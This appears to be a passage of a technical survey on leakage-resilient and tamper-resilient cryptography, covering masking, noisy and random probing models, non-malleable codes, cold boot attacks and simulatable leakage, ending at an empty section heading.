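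The simplest scheme resembles ElGamal but uses two public group elements, γ and η. The secret key is a pair of random exponents a and b, and the public key is h = γᵃηᵇ. The sender picks a random y, sends γʸ and ηʸ, and masks the message with bits derived from hʸ. The receiver computes (γʸ)ᵃ(ηʸ)ᵇ, which equals hʸ, and removes the mask. If the group has q elements, q different secret keys fit each public key, because each b has exactly one matching a.

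The security proof is again a reduction to the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem, but now the solver chooses a and b itself, so it can compute any leakage the attacker requests. The solver treats the three elements it receives as η, γʸ and ηʸ. If the triple is real, the attacker sees an ordinary ciphertext. If the triple is random, the last element is unrelated to ηʸ, and the mask depends on which of the q secret keys the solver chose. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power could not determine which key that was from the public key and the ciphertext.

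The leak can help the attacker only by reducing the min-entropy of that mask. If q is about 2²⁵⁶, the secret key is 512 bits long and the mask starts with 256 bits of min-entropy. A leak of 100 bits leaves at least 156. The scheme then applies a randomness extractor, a function that turns a partly unpredictable string into a shorter, almost uniform one. The scheme can remain secure after leaking nearly half of its secret key, and Naor and Segev proved that two other schemes can do so after leaking nearly all of theirs. When the attacker may also request decryptions, Naor and Segev's efficient schemes tolerate leakage of about a quarter of the key if the requests stop before the target ciphertext arrives, and about a sixth if they continue afterwards.

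The key must not leak after the attacker has seen the target ciphertext, because a leakage function could then decrypt the ciphertext and return a bit that identifies the message. Hazay and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for such leaks, which is that leaking a given number of bits reveals at most that many bits about the message.

A limit on length also doesn't fit cold boot attacks well, because the attacker gets a noisy copy of the memory that is as long as the memory itself. Naor and Segev therefore also allow leaks of any length that leave enough min-entropy in the key. But the guessing argument doesn't help when the leaked string is that long, and Hazay and colleagues point out that ordinary security doesn't guarantee that a scheme can tolerate losing even one bit of entropy.

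Hazay and colleagues also show that any public-key encryption scheme can be made leakage-resilient, without special mathematics. They generate two key pairs, publish both public keys, and keep only one secret key, chosen by a coin flip. The public keys do not reveal which secret key was kept, so one bit of uncertainty remains. Repeating this n times gives a scheme that tolerates roughly n leaked bits, but the owner has to store n decryption keys. If each is 2,000 bits long, tolerating 100 bits of leakage takes a 200,000-bit key, of which only 0.05% may leak. The paper's improved version tolerates a somewhat larger fraction, though still a small one.

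### Deliberately huge keys

Alwen and colleagues distinguish two ways to bound leakage. A relative bound is a fraction of the key's length, which suits an attacker who gets an imperfect reading of it however long the key is. An absolute bound is a fixed amount, such as the number of gigabytes malware can send out before anyone notices.

The bounded retrieval model tolerates a fixed absolute amount of leakage by making the secret key larger than that amount. Malware may read the entire key and send out any function of it, provided the total sent stays below the bound. Storage is cheap, but reading gigabytes for every login would be impractical, so the scheme must let an honest user read only a small part of the key. The public key and the messages must also stay short.

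In the login system that Alwen and colleagues describe, the client stores a long list of secret keys. The server picks a few positions at random and checks that the client has the secret keys at those positions. The number of positions depends on the desired level of security, not on the length of the list. The setup procedure signs each public key and gives the signed copies to the client, so the server stores only the short key that verifies those signatures instead of an equally long list of public keys. Neither side stores the signing key, which must not leak at all.

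An intruder who has copied half the entries in a very long list has about a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of having all of 128 randomly chosen entries. But malware can also send out a compressed mixture of all the entries, and then a thousand copies of a scheme may not tolerate a thousand times as much leakage. *On the Insecurity of Parallel Repetition for Leakage Resilience* (2010) constructs schemes for which they do not. The login system avoids the problem by using a function with many inputs for each output. The uncertainty about which input the client holds then adds up across the copies, much as it does when many secret keys fit one public key.

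### Stream ciphers that leak in every round

Any fixed key that keeps leaking eventually has no secrecy left. The guessing argument doesn't avoid this problem, because one leaked bit in each of 128 rounds multiplies the attacker's chances by up to 2¹²⁸, which is the entire safety margin of a 128-bit key.

Changing the key after every round is not enough to protect a cipher if the leakage function takes the whole state as input. Suppose a cipher has a 256-bit state and updates it by a fixed rule. In each round, the leakage function can compute the state the cipher will have in round 256 and return a different bit of it. By round 256, the attacker knows that entire state.

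*Leakage-Resilient Cryptography* (Dziembowski and Pietrzak, 2008) prevents the leakage function from computing future states by returning to the axiom that only computation leaks. Its stream cipher, which turns a short key into a long series of pseudorandom blocks, splits its secret state into two parts and uses them in alternate rounds. In each round the attacker receives λ bits computed from the part in use, with no limit on the total over the cipher's lifetime. Future states also depend on the idle part, which the leakage function cannot see. The idle part must not leak, or at least must leak independently of the part in use.

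The cipher's next block looks random even to an attacker who has all the earlier blocks and leakage. If the round that produces the block also leaks, the attacker may receive the first λ bits of the block, so the block can at best be unpredictable. Micali and Reyzin found the same split between unpredictability and indistinguishability. The amount that may leak per round depends on the pseudorandom generator inside the cipher. It is at least logarithmic in the security parameter, and it can be a constant fraction of the state if breaking the generator takes exponential effort.

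Pietrzak (2009), in *A Leakage-Resilient Mode of Operation*, simplified the design so that it needs only a weak pseudorandom function, which is a keyed function whose outputs look random when its inputs are random. A standard block cipher such as AES can serve as one. The new cipher keeps two secret keys and one public value. In each round, the function takes one key and the public value and computes a replacement for that key and the next public value, which is also the output. The next round uses the other key.

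An ordinary pseudorandom function has to look random even on inputs the attacker chooses, and no such function survives leakage. The attacker can have the leakage function return a few bits of the output for a particular input, then request that input and compare. With a weak pseudorandom function, the attacker has to wait for that input to come up by chance. Pietrzak proved that λ leaked bits increase an attacker's advantage by at most a factor of about 2^λ, plus a small extra term, though the proof covers somewhat less powerful attackers than the original assumption. He leaves it to engineers to keep each round's leakage below λ, and the proof doesn't address whether they can verify that they have.

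Allowing arbitrary leakage functions makes these proofs strong, but it also rules out designs that may be adequate. Kocher suggested a cipher that repeatedly applies a hash function to its state. In Pietrzak's model, the run-forward attack breaks this cipher with one leaked bit per step, even if the hash function is ideal. Pietrzak cautions that such designs are not necessarily insecure against the side channels that occur in practice. A chip's power consumption is unlikely to reveal what the chip will compute 256 steps later.

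### Refreshing a key that leaks

Changing the secret key is harder in public-key systems, because other people rely on the public key staying the same. In 2010 two groups found ways to keep changing the secret key behind a fixed public key while allowing some leakage from the whole key in every period. *Cryptography Against Continuous Memory Attacks*, by Dodis, Haralambiev and colleagues, did this for signatures, identification and key agreement. *Overcoming the Hole in the Bucket*, by Brakerski, Kalai and colleagues, did it for encryption and signatures. Neither group relied on the axiom that only computation leaks.

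Each refresh has to use new random numbers, or the run-forward attack would work again. *Cryptography Against Continual Memory Leakage* (Kalai and Chen, 2011) describes a construction based on linear equations. The public key fixes the equations, and the secret key consists of two solutions. To refresh the secret key, the device replaces both solutions with random combinations of them.

In a small invented example, the equation is x + 2y + 3z = 0 modulo 7 and the stored solutions are (1, 1, 6) and (2, 0, 4). Three times the first plus twice the second is (0, 3, 5) modulo 7, which is also a solution. The real construction hides the numbers in exponents and has many more unknowns, so combinations of the two stored solutions make up only a tiny part of all the solutions. The leaks do not reveal which part, so an attacker who forged a key would almost certainly find a solution outside that part.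 The proof shows that this would solve a problem believed to be hard.

Earlier proofs relied on the secret key having some min-entropy left after all the leakage, an approach that does not work when the total leakage can exceed the length of the key. Dodis and colleagues instead define "good" and "bad" keys, both of which pass verification, though the real device uses only good ones. In the proof, they replace good keys with bad ones, one period at a time, and show that the leakage from a single period is too short for the replacement to change the attacker's behaviour noticeably. After the last replacement, the attacker has seen leakage only from bad keys but would still have to produce a good one, which the scheme's underlying encryption makes infeasible. Because each step involves only one period's leakage, the proof does not need to limit the total.

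Their schemes tolerate leakage of about half the secret key per period under a Diffie–Hellman assumption in suitable groups, or about a third under a weaker assumption. The encryption schemes by Brakerski and colleagues tolerate leakage of just under half the key, or nearly all of it under a less standard assumption. Two parties who share a secret can refresh their copies independently and still communicate, although their keys then differ.

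The device must completely erase each old key, or an attacker could keep collecting bits of the original key until they had all of it. The refresh is also vulnerable because it handles the old key, the new key and the random numbers that connect them. Brakerski and colleagues could allow only a logarithmic number of bits to leak during each refresh under their standard assumptions. By April 2011, Kalai and Chen could cite newer encryption and signature schemes that let the random numbers used in the refresh leak too.

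## Can a whole computation be protected while an attacker watches or alters it?

The schemes that refresh their keys each protect one kind of task, such as signing or encryption. Anyone who wants to protect a different program has to design a new scheme and prove it secure. *On Leakage-Resilient Cryptography* points out that even then, the proof covers only the security property the designer had in mind, and the algorithm's other properties may not hold under leakage.

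Cryptographers have looked for a compiler, a procedure that turns any program into one that does the same job but stays secure while it leaks information. They usually require that someone who observes the converted program learn nothing beyond what its inputs and outputs reveal. To prove this, they construct a simulator that produces convincing fake leakage from the inputs and outputs alone. Whether such a compiler exists depends on what the attacker can measure.

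### Splitting a bit into shares

*Private Circuits* (Ishai, Sahai and Wagner, 2003) presents a compiler that protects circuits against an attacker who places metal needles on a chip's wires. In its probing model, the attacker reads the exact values on any t wires in each clock cycle and can move the needles between cycles. The number t represents the cost of the attack, since a probing station with five needles costs considerably more than a station with one.

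Their defence is masking. The chip replaces each secret bit x with several random bits, called shares, whose XOR is x. (The XOR of some bits, written ⊕, is 1 if an odd number of them are 1.) With three shares, the chip picks the first two by coin flips and sets the third so that the XOR is x. If x is 1, the shares are 100, 010, 001 or 111, each with probability 1/4. If x is 0, they are 000, 011, 101 or 110, again with probability 1/4 each. In both cases any two positions are equally likely to hold 00, 01, 10 or 11, so an attacker who reads two shares learns nothing about x.

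The chip also has to compute on the shares without putting them together. To apply NOT, it flips one share. To XOR two secret bits, it XORs their shares position by position. AND is harder, because a AND b is the XOR of all nine products aᵢbⱼ, and the order in which the chip adds them up matters. If it first computed a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₁b₃, the wire with the result would carry a₁ AND b, and an attacker who read a 1 there would know that b is 1.

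Ishai and colleagues use fresh random bits to hide these intermediate sums:

1. For each pair of positions i < j, generate a random bit zᵢⱼ.
2. Compute zⱼᵢ = (zᵢⱼ ⊕ aᵢbⱼ) ⊕ aⱼbᵢ, starting with the brackets.
3. Compute each output share cᵢ as the XOR of aᵢbᵢ and all the bits zᵢⱼ whose first index is i.

Suppose a and b are both 1, with shares (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the random bits are z₁₂ = 1, z₁₃ = 0 and z₂₃ = 1. Step 2 gives z₂₁ = 0, z₃₁ = 0 and z₃₂ = 0. The output shares are then c₁ = 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 = 1, c₂ = 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 0 and c₃ = 0 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 0 = 0. Their XOR is 1, as it should be. Each random bit enters two of the output shares, so it cancels in their XOR.

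The proof uses a simulator that isn't given a or b. To reproduce the value on any one wire, it needs the input shares from at most two positions, so if the attacker reads t wires, it needs at most 2t positions. With 2t + 1 shares, at least one share of each secret bit is missing, and the others are independent random bits. The simulator chooses those bits at random and computes the wires as the real circuit would. Its output has exactly the same distribution as the real leakage, so the guarantee holds against attackers with unlimited computing power. By this argument, three shares protect against an attacker who reads one wire, though a small change to the construction reduces the general requirement to t + 1 shares.

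The three-share version of a single AND gate uses nine AND gates, 12 XOR gates and three random bits. Protecting the same gate against ten needles takes 21 shares, which requires 441 AND gates, 840 XOR gates and 210 random bits. With protection against t needles, a circuit of n gates grows to a size of order nt². A key in memory needs twice the protection, because an attacker can read t of its shares as they enter memory at the end of one cycle and another t as they leave it at the start of the next.

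Ishai and colleagues also proposed hiding each useful bit at a random position among many dummy wires, which takes less computation when t is very large. *Secure Wire Shuffling in the Probing Model* (Coron and Spignoli, 2021) reduces this method's running time to order t, but its AES implementation outperforms masking only when t is at least 6,000.

### How noise compounds over shares

A power measurement picks up a little of everything the chip does, mixed with noise, rather than the exact values on a few wires. Prouff and Rivain (2013), in *Masking against Side-Channel Attacks*, therefore object that a probing proof does not cover an attacker who uses all of the leakage. They also doubt the bounded leakage model, because a power recording usually contains far more data than the secret. They prefer the noisy leakage model, in which the attacker gets an unreliable reading of every share.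 That model goes back to work by Chari, Jutla, Rao and Rohatgi in 1999.

Noise and masking are much stronger together than apart. Suppose an attacker's reading of a share is right 55% of the time and wrong 45%. The difference, 0.1, is the correlation between the reading and the share. If the secret has two shares, the attacker XORs the two readings, and the result is right when both readings are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. The correlation with the secret is therefore 0.01. Each additional share multiplies the correlation by 0.1. With four shares it is 0.0001, and the attacker's guess is right 50.005% of the time.

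The number of measurements an attacker needs grows roughly as one over the square of the correlation. An unmasked bit takes about 100 measurements to recover, and a bit split into four shares takes about 100 million. Matching this protection without masking would require about a thousand times more noise. But masking is useless in this model if there is no noise, because a correlation of 1 stays at 1 when multiplied by itself. The calculation also assumes that the noise in each reading is independent and that no reading mixes several shares, which is not always true of real chips.

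Chari and colleagues considered only shares at rest, but a chip uses each share repeatedly during a computation. In the AND construction with k shares, every share enters k products, so an attacker can average k readings of it. The noise therefore has to grow with k.

Prouff and Rivain gave the first security proof for an entire masked cipher under noisy leakage. They assume that the designer can raise a noise parameter ω in proportion to the number of shares, and they show that with k shares, the leakage from one encryption reveals at most about ω⁻ᵏ bits of information about the plaintext and key. The proof requires a leak-free component that replaces a set of shares with fresh shares of the same secret. It also leaves out what an attacker could learn by combining the leakage with known plaintext-ciphertext pairs. A few such pairs usually determine a cipher's key completely, even though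 nobody can compute the key from them, so Shannon information about the key stops being a useful measure once the attacker has them.

### Replacing a noisy reading with an occasional exact one

*Unifying Leakage Models* (Duc, Dziembowski and Faust, 2014) removed both limitations by reducing noisy leakage to probing. For example, a reading that is right 55% of the time has the same statistics as one produced by looking at the true bit with probability 0.1 and flipping a coin otherwise, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. An attacker with such readings therefore learns no more than one who sees each wire's true value with probability 0.1 and otherwise sees nothing.

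They prove this for noise in general. A reading is δ-noisy if it shifts the probabilities of a uniformly random value by at most δ on average. The shift is measured by statistical distance, the largest advantage anyone could have in telling the distributions before and after the reading apart. The 55% reading shifts the probabilities of 0 and 1 from 50% each to 55% and 45%, so δ is 0.05. If a wire can carry N values, an attacker who sees the exact value with probability at most δN can reproduce any δ-noisy reading. For a single bit, N is 2, which gives the probability of 0.1 in the example.

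This leaves an attacker who sees a random set of wires, known as the random probing model. If each of ℓ wires leaks independently with probability ε, εℓ wires leak on average, and the chance that at least twice as many leak is at most e^(−εℓ/3). Outside those rare cases, the attacker sees fewer than 2εℓ wires, and the 2003 proof applies. Because it is a simulation proof, it also covers attackers who combine the leakage with plaintexts and ciphertexts.

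The reduction gives weak bounds, however. For a circuit with G gates and d shares, whose wires each carry one of N values, the theorem tolerates noise with δ up to 1/((28d + 16)N), and the simulation fails with probability at most G·e^(−d/12). Protecting a circuit of 10,000 gates with a failure probability of 2⁻⁸⁰ would therefore take 776 shares per bit, and the theorem would apply only if each of the attacker's readings were right at most 50.0023% of the time. A single AND gate would need more than 600,000 products. If the wires carry bytes, as in AES, N is 256 and the limit on δ falls to about one in 5.6 million.

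Later proofs improved on these numbers. The 2019 paper *Unifying Leakage Models on a Rényi Day* identifies the reduction's dependence on N as an important weakness and obtains a tighter bound by measuring noise differently. In *Tight Bounds in the Noisy Leakage Model*, Masure and Standaert (2023) describe the direct proofs from 2013, 2015 and 2019 as complementary, because each one's weaknesses are absent from at least one of the others.

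Other researchers concentrate on the middle step, random probing. Belaïd (2026), in *Design and Analysis of Secure Cryptographic Implementations in the Random Probing Model*, calls it the best trade-off between a realistic model and a convenient one. For small circuits, a program can check every possible set of leaked wires. Her example, a two-share multiplication with 21 wires, has about two million such sets, and checking them takes at most three milliseconds. No single wire reveals the secret, but 49 of the 210 pairs do. Her full list of counts gives a probability of about 0.47% that the leaked wires cannot be simulated if each wire leaks with probability 1%, and about 0.005% if each leaks with probability 0.1%.

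This method is impractical for a whole cipher, so researchers check small components and combine the results. A method from 2021 keeps a table of which input shares an attacker effectively learns for every set of output shares. For a component with one input and one output, each split into ten shares, the table has 2²⁰ entries, about a million. At the Eurocrypt conference in 2025, Belaïd, Rivain and Rossi presented a version that needs only 121 entries because it records just how many shares are involved. Belaïd, Normand and Rivain presented a refinement at Asiacrypt later that year.

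These methods now give concrete guarantees for AES, but they are resource-intensive and assume that wires rarely leak. Belaïd's comparisons assume that each wire leaks with probability 2⁻¹⁶ or 2⁻²⁰ (about one in 65,000 or one in a million), and the most demanding scheme uses over a million random values. The open problems she lists include more efficient components, ciphers that are easier to mask, and a tighter link between random probing and physical leakage.

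### Why no compiler can handle one arbitrary bit

No compiler can protect every program against an efficient leakage function of the attacker's choice, even if the function returns only one bit per run. Rothblum credits this observation to Russell Impagliazzo. It follows from the impossibility of general obfuscation, a result from the 2001 paper by Boaz Barak and colleagues, *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*.

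Their basic idea is a program that gives away a secret to anyone who has its code. In a simplified version, the program contains two long random strings, α and β, and a random bit b. It has two modes:

- In lookup mode, it takes a string as input and returns β if the string is α. Otherwise it returns 0.
- In test mode, it takes another program as input and runs that program on α. It returns b if the result is β, and 0 otherwise.

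Someone who can only submit inputs has almost no chance of learning b. They would have to guess α, or submit a program that happens to output β when it receives α. If both strings are 128 bits long, the probability that any of a million attempts succeeds is around 2⁻¹⁰⁸. But someone who has the code can submit the program's lookup mode as the input to its test mode. Lookup mode turns α into β, so test mode returns b.

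Rewriting the code doesn't prevent this. However thoroughly a compiler scrambles the program, the result must still perform both functions, and so it will still pass its own test. (A circuit takes inputs of a fixed size and may be too small to accept a description of itself. Barak and colleagues get around this with encryption that lets the attacker work through the circuit one gate at a time.)

Suppose a compiled version of this program runs on a leaky device. A leakage function that receives the entire internal state has a working copy of the program, so it can run the self-test inside the device and return the single bit b. A simulator that sees only inputs and outputs can do little better than guess b at random. The compiler has therefore failed, because the leakage reveals something that the inputs and outputs do not.

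Leakage does even more damage to some programs. Barak and colleagues constructed keyed functions that look random from the outside, but anyone who has working code for one can compute its entire key. If the key has k bits, an attacker can recover it by leaking one bit from each of k runs. Refreshing the internal state between runs does not help, because every refreshed state is still a working copy of the same function.

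The result shows that some programs are impossible to protect, not that all are. The public-key schemes in the previous section, for example, tolerate arbitrary short leaks within their limits. The result requires a leakage function that reads the whole state at once and is powerful enough to run the program. It also concerns the strict standard under which leakage must reveal nothing beyond the inputs and outputs. It is consistent with the guessing argument, because one leaked bit can double the chance of guessing b, and here that chance rises from 1/2 to 1.

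Each working compiler avoids the result by restricting the leakage function. An attacker with t needles sees too little of the state to run the program. *Protecting Circuits from Leakage* (Faust, Rabin and colleagues, 2010) lets the function read every wire outside a small protected component, but limits it to a fixed number of layers of logic gates. Circuits this shallow cannot XOR a long list of shares, but they can estimate how many wires carry a 1, which attackers routinely measure in practice. The protected component holds no secrets and only supplies random strings of a particular form.

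*How to Compute in the Presence of Leakage* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2012) assumes instead that only computation leaks. It represents a secret bit by two lists of bits, a key and a ciphertext. Multiplying the lists position by position and XORing the products gives the secret. For example, the key 1011 and the ciphertext 1100 give the products 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the secret is 1. No step of the program handles both lists while the secret needs protection, so no leakage function receives both.

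This compiler works for every program and tolerates a fixed amount of leakage from each step, however many times the program runs. It doesn't need leak-free hardware or an unproven assumption about hard problems, both of which Goldwasser and Rothblum's 2010 compiler required. It protects even against leakage functions that no efficient algorithm could compute. The computation needed to replace one gate grows at least as fast as the square of the security parameter.

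### Comparing a leaky system with a leaky ideal

*Leakage-Tolerant Interactive Protocols* (2012), by Nir Bitansky, Ran Canetti and Shai Halevi, relaxes the standard for security instead of restricting the leakage. Cryptographers usually define a protocol's security by comparing it with an ideal system where a trusted party does the job. To send a secret message in the ideal system, for example, the sender gives it to the trusted party, who passes it to the receiver. Ordinarily nothing leaks in the ideal system, but Bitansky and colleagues allow leakage there too. A protocol is leakage-tolerant if an attacker who obtains λ bits about a participant's real internal state can do no more harm than one who obtains λ bits about that participant's data in the ideal system.

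For example, suppose a sender encrypts a 1,000-bit message with a 128-bit key. An attacker who records the ciphertext and then obtains 128 bits of leakage can learn the whole key and decrypt all 1,000 bits of the message. This protocol is therefore not leakage-tolerant, because in the ideal system 128 bits of leakage would reveal at most 128 bits about the message.

The one-time pad tolerates leakage when its key is as long as the message. The ciphertext is c = m ⊕ k, where m is the message and k the key, so k = c ⊕ m. Once c is public, a leakage function can compute from m alone anything it could compute from m and k together. A simulator can therefore publish a random string as the ciphertext, rewrite the attacker's leakage function as a function of the message, and request that leakage from the ideal system. The attacker gets λ bits in both the real and ideal systems. Bitansky and colleagues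 use a general form of this argument, in which a protocol tolerates leakage if a simulator can choose a ciphertext first and later find an internal state that makes it consistent with any message.

Leakage tolerance allows a one-bit leak that lets an attacker tell two one-time-pad messages apart, because one bit of leakage about the message in the ideal system would let the attacker do the same. The self-testing program is not a counterexample under this definition either, because an ideal system that leaks one bit about the program's secrets can leak b.

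However, leakage tolerance only guarantees security relative to an ideal system that also leaks. If the message is a single bit, such as an order to attack or retreat, a leakage-tolerant protocol may reveal all of it, so someone still has to decide whether the ideal system is acceptable when it leaks.

### When the attacker changes the secret

All these models assume that the attacker only observes. Masking cannot solve the problems that tampering creates, and it even makes some attacks easier. If a chip stores a secret bit as three shares, an attacker can flip the secret by flipping any one of them, without needing to know its value.

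Tampering can also leak information. An attacker who forces one bit of a key to 0 and runs the device again can see whether the output changes. If it does, the bit was 1. Gennaro, Lysyanskaya and colleagues studied a general form of this attack in their 2004 paper on algorithmic tamper-proof security. Their attacker chooses any efficiently computable function f, replaces the stored key with f(key), and then uses the device normally.

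Without further protection, no useful device is secure against this attacker. The attacker can apply a function that leaves the key alone if its first bit is 1 and otherwise overwrites it with a key the attacker knows. The attacker can tell from the device's answer which key it used, and so learns the first bit. If the function also keeps a copy of the original key elsewhere in memory, or if the attacker can apply each function to the original key, the attacker can repeat this for each bit and learn a 256-bit key in 256 runs.

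Gennaro and colleagues showed that two additions are enough to secure most common kinds of cryptography, and that both are necessary in the general model. First, the manufacturer signs the secret key, and the device checks the signature each time using a public key that nobody can alter. Second, the device destroys its secret if the check fails.

The following count, reconstructed here and not quoted from the paper, shows why destroying the secret is important. Suppose the attacker cannot obtain another key with a valid signature. Every attempt then either leaves the key unchanged or triggers the self-destruction. The attacker can still learn a bit by making a change that damages the key only if that bit is 0, but the first failure ends the attack. After q attempts, there are only q + 1 possible histories, because the device either failed at one of the q attempts or survived them all. The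 failures therefore leak at most log₂(q + 1) bits in total, or about 20 bits for a million attempts. If the device instead reported an error and restored the key, each attempt could leak a new bit.

The proof also needs limits on the attacker. The function f must be efficient, because a function with unlimited computing power could forge the manufacturer's signature. It also must not be able to alter the public key that the device uses to check that signature.

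### Codes that an attacker cannot usefully edit

In *Non-Malleable Codes* (2010), Dziembowski, Pietrzak and Wichs proposed a way to do without the manufacturer's signature. The device stores its secret in encoded form and decodes it before each use. A code is non-malleable against a set of tampering functions if, after the attacker applies any of them, decoding gives either the original secret or something unrelated to it, such as an error or a fixed value. More exactly, for each function, a simulator must be able to predict the distribution of outcomes without knowing the secret, where "unchanged" is an allowed outcome.

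This requirement is weaker than detecting every change. No code can detect an attacker who overwrites the whole memory with a valid encoding of 0, but that attacker learns nothing about the old secret. The definition rules out changing the secret to a related one, such as the original with its last bit flipped.

Dziembowski and colleagues built an efficient code to protect against attackers who tamper with each stored bit separately, by keeping it, flipping it, or setting it to 0 or 1. It combines secret sharing, the technique behind masking, with a code that detects changes. An attacker who sets one stored bit to 0 may learn whether it was already 0, but this doesn't help, because each stored bit taken alone is random whatever the secret is. After each use, the device encodes the secret again with new random bits, so the attacker can't build up knowledge of one encoding.

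No non-malleable code can protect against every efficient tampering function. The decoding procedure is public, so a function that reads the whole encoding can decode it, flip the last bit of the secret, and encode the result. As in the one-bit result, the attacker's function does inside the device what the device itself can do. The attacker's functions must therefore be restricted, but the restrictions need not be severe. In an idealised model where everyone has access to a perfectly random function, Dziembowski and colleagues obtained efficient codes even when each bit of the altered encoding may depend on 99% of the original bits.

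Non-malleable codes protect stored secrets if the circuits that decode and use them work correctly, but glitching can disrupt those circuits too. *Private Circuits II* (Ishai, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2006) gave the first constructions in which no part of the circuit has to be free from tampering. The attacker may alter any number of wires over time, but only a limited number of new ones in each cycle. The circuit erases its memory when it detects serious interference.

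These guarantees protect secrets but don't ensure correct behaviour. An attacker can still make a device with a non-malleable code run on an unrelated key and give wrong answers, or make a self-destructing device erase itself. A smart card's owner can replace an erased card, and losing the card is usually better than revealing the key. For a system valued for what it does, such as an agent that its environment can alter, secrecy may not matter most.

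## Do the leakage assumptions hold on real devices?

Every proof of security under leakage depends on assumptions about the hardware, and researchers have tested many of these on real devices. The axiom that only computation leaks was the first to be challenged, four years after Micali and Reyzin published their paper.

### Keys in idle memory

A computer's working memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge drains away, so the computer has to keep restoring it. In *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman, Schoen and colleagues showed that some data can survive for a minute after the power goes off, although most security experts had assumed it vanished almost immediately. They filled the memory of several computers with a known pattern, cut the power and counted the errors. The machine whose data faded fastest lost everything in about 2.5 seconds. On the oldest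 machine, 41% of the bits were wrong after a minute; 50% would mean that no information was left.

Cooling the chips slows the decay. Halderman and colleagues sprayed them with an upturned can of compressed-air duster, which cooled them to about −50 °C. After ten minutes without power, typically fewer than 1% of the bits had changed. A memory module that spent an hour in liquid nitrogen had errors in 0.17% of its bits. A thief therefore has time to take the memory out of a locked laptop, put it into another computer and copy its contents. Such attacks defeated several disk-encryption products, including BitLocker, TrueCrypt and FileVault.

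An attacker can recover the key even if the copy has a few errors. To save time, encryption software often keeps in memory a list of round keys computed from the AES key. For a 128-bit key, the list is 1,408 bits long, and an attacker can use this redundancy to correct errors. With 10% of the bits decayed, Halderman and colleagues could reconstruct nearly any 128-bit key within a few seconds.

These keys leaked while no computation was using them. Micali and Reyzin's theorems still hold, because their model lets a designer store keys on a disk instead of in memory. But people encrypt a laptop's disk because a thief could read it, so they can't leave the key there unprotected. BitLocker could use a separate security chip, but in its basic mode the computer unlocked the disk at start-up without asking the user for a secret. A thief could therefore steal a switched-off laptop, switch it on and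 read the key from memory.

In response, cryptographers developed memory-leakage models, in which idle keys can leak too. An early method of refreshing keys still relied on a master key that must never leak. Dodis and colleagues removed the need for that key.

But these models still limit how much may leak, and a cold memory chip can exceed the limits. In a simplified example that is not in the paper, an attacker copies a 1,000-bit key, and each bit of the copy has an independent 99.9% chance of being right. The entire copy is then right with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves the key with only 1.4 bits of min-entropy. Refreshing the key, as in the schemes by Brakerski and colleagues, doesn't help if the attacker can copy nearly all of it between refreshes.

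### Power traces longer than the key

A limit on the length of leakage is harder to justify for power measurements. Standaert, Pereira and Yu, in *Leakage-Resilient Symmetric Cryptography Under Empirically Verifiable Assumptions* (2013), describe an attack for which Moradi recorded 200,000 power traces. Each trace covered one microsecond at about a billion samples per second, so it had about a thousand samples and was much longer than an AES key. Together, the traces filled more than 1.5 gigabytes.

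The problem remains even if the leakage is far simpler than a real trace. AES with a 128-bit key has ten rounds. Suppose that each round leaks, without noise, the number of 1s in its 128-bit state. Each count takes about seven bits to write down, so one encryption leaks roughly 70 bits.

A trace can be long without revealing much, because many of its samples repeat one another. Earlier proofs had therefore used a weaker condition that allows long leakage if the next key keeps enough pseudoentropy. For an n-bit key, this means that no efficient test, given the leakage, can tell the real key from those in some set of 2^(n−λ) alternatives.

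Standaert and colleagues object that such a test receives the candidate key along with the trace, so it can predict what the device would have been handling and check whether the trace fits. Most wrong keys fail this check. Real attackers are weaker because they don't have the key and have to guess it in pieces. Someone who guesses one byte of AES's state can predict that byte's effect on the power, but the other 15 bytes act as noise. To meet the pseudoentropy condition, engineers therefore have to do more than protect a chip against known attacks, which is already difficult, and a laboratory has no practical way to confirm that the chip meets it.

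### A game that a laboratory can play

Standaert and colleagues proposed to stop describing the leakage function, because calculating it would mean solving Maxwell's equations for the whole circuit. Pereira, Peters and Standaert note in *Mode-Level Side-Channel Countermeasures* (2023) that this can take weeks with design software, while the physical circuit produces the leakage instantly. Simulatable leakage therefore lets the simulator run the same hardware as the real device, but the simulator must produce its fake traces without the secret key.

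The q-sim game tests whether it succeeds:

1. The challenger picks two random keys, k and k\*, and flips a coin.
2. The attacker chooses up to q messages. For each one, the attacker receives the correct encryption under k and a trace. Depending on the coin, the traces all come from the real device or all come from the simulator, which gets the message, the ciphertext and k\*, but not k.
3. Once, the attacker may request a simulated trace of an encryption whose output is k if the other traces are real, or k\* if they are fake. This covers ciphers that use one key to produce the next.
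4. The attacker says which kind of traces they were.

The attacker can prepare by measuring the device with other keys. Leakage is q-simulatable if some simulator keeps the advantage of every attacker with given resources below a small number ε. An evaluation laboratory can play this game, because it controls both keys. (Testers could play a similar game to find out whether an AI model can tell a test from ordinary use.)

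The value of q matters a great deal. If a device's key is the XOR of q random parts and each run leaks a different part, an attacker knows nothing about the key after q − 1 runs and all of it after q runs.

With this assumption, Standaert and colleagues could prove the security of a much simpler generator than the earlier ones, which had to split their state in two. The generator encrypts two fixed messages under each key, using one result as the output and the other as the next key, so the attacker sees only two encryptions per key. After l rounds, the attacker's advantage is at most 2l times the sum of the cipher's ordinary insecurity and the simulator's ε. If both are 2⁻⁴⁰, the limit after 1,000 rounds is about 2⁻²⁸, or one in 270 million.

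They also described a simulator that fakes the power trace of encrypting a message x to a ciphertext y. It encrypts x under k\* and keeps the first half of the trace. It then decrypts y under k\*, re-encrypts the result, and keeps the second half of that trace. The joined trace is consistent with x at the start and with y at the end.

An attacker trying to tell a real trace from one spliced together by the simulator might look for the key in the outer rounds or for the seam in the middle. Standaert and colleagues thought both approaches could fail on suitable hardware. In a public contest that had run for two years, the best attack on one AES chip still had almost no chance of finding the key from fewer than ten encryptions. The simulator could hide the seam by joining the two halves between bursts of activity. Standaert and colleagues compared the frequency spectra of real and spliced traces,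 found no significant difference, and invited others to try to distinguish them.

### How the simulator failed

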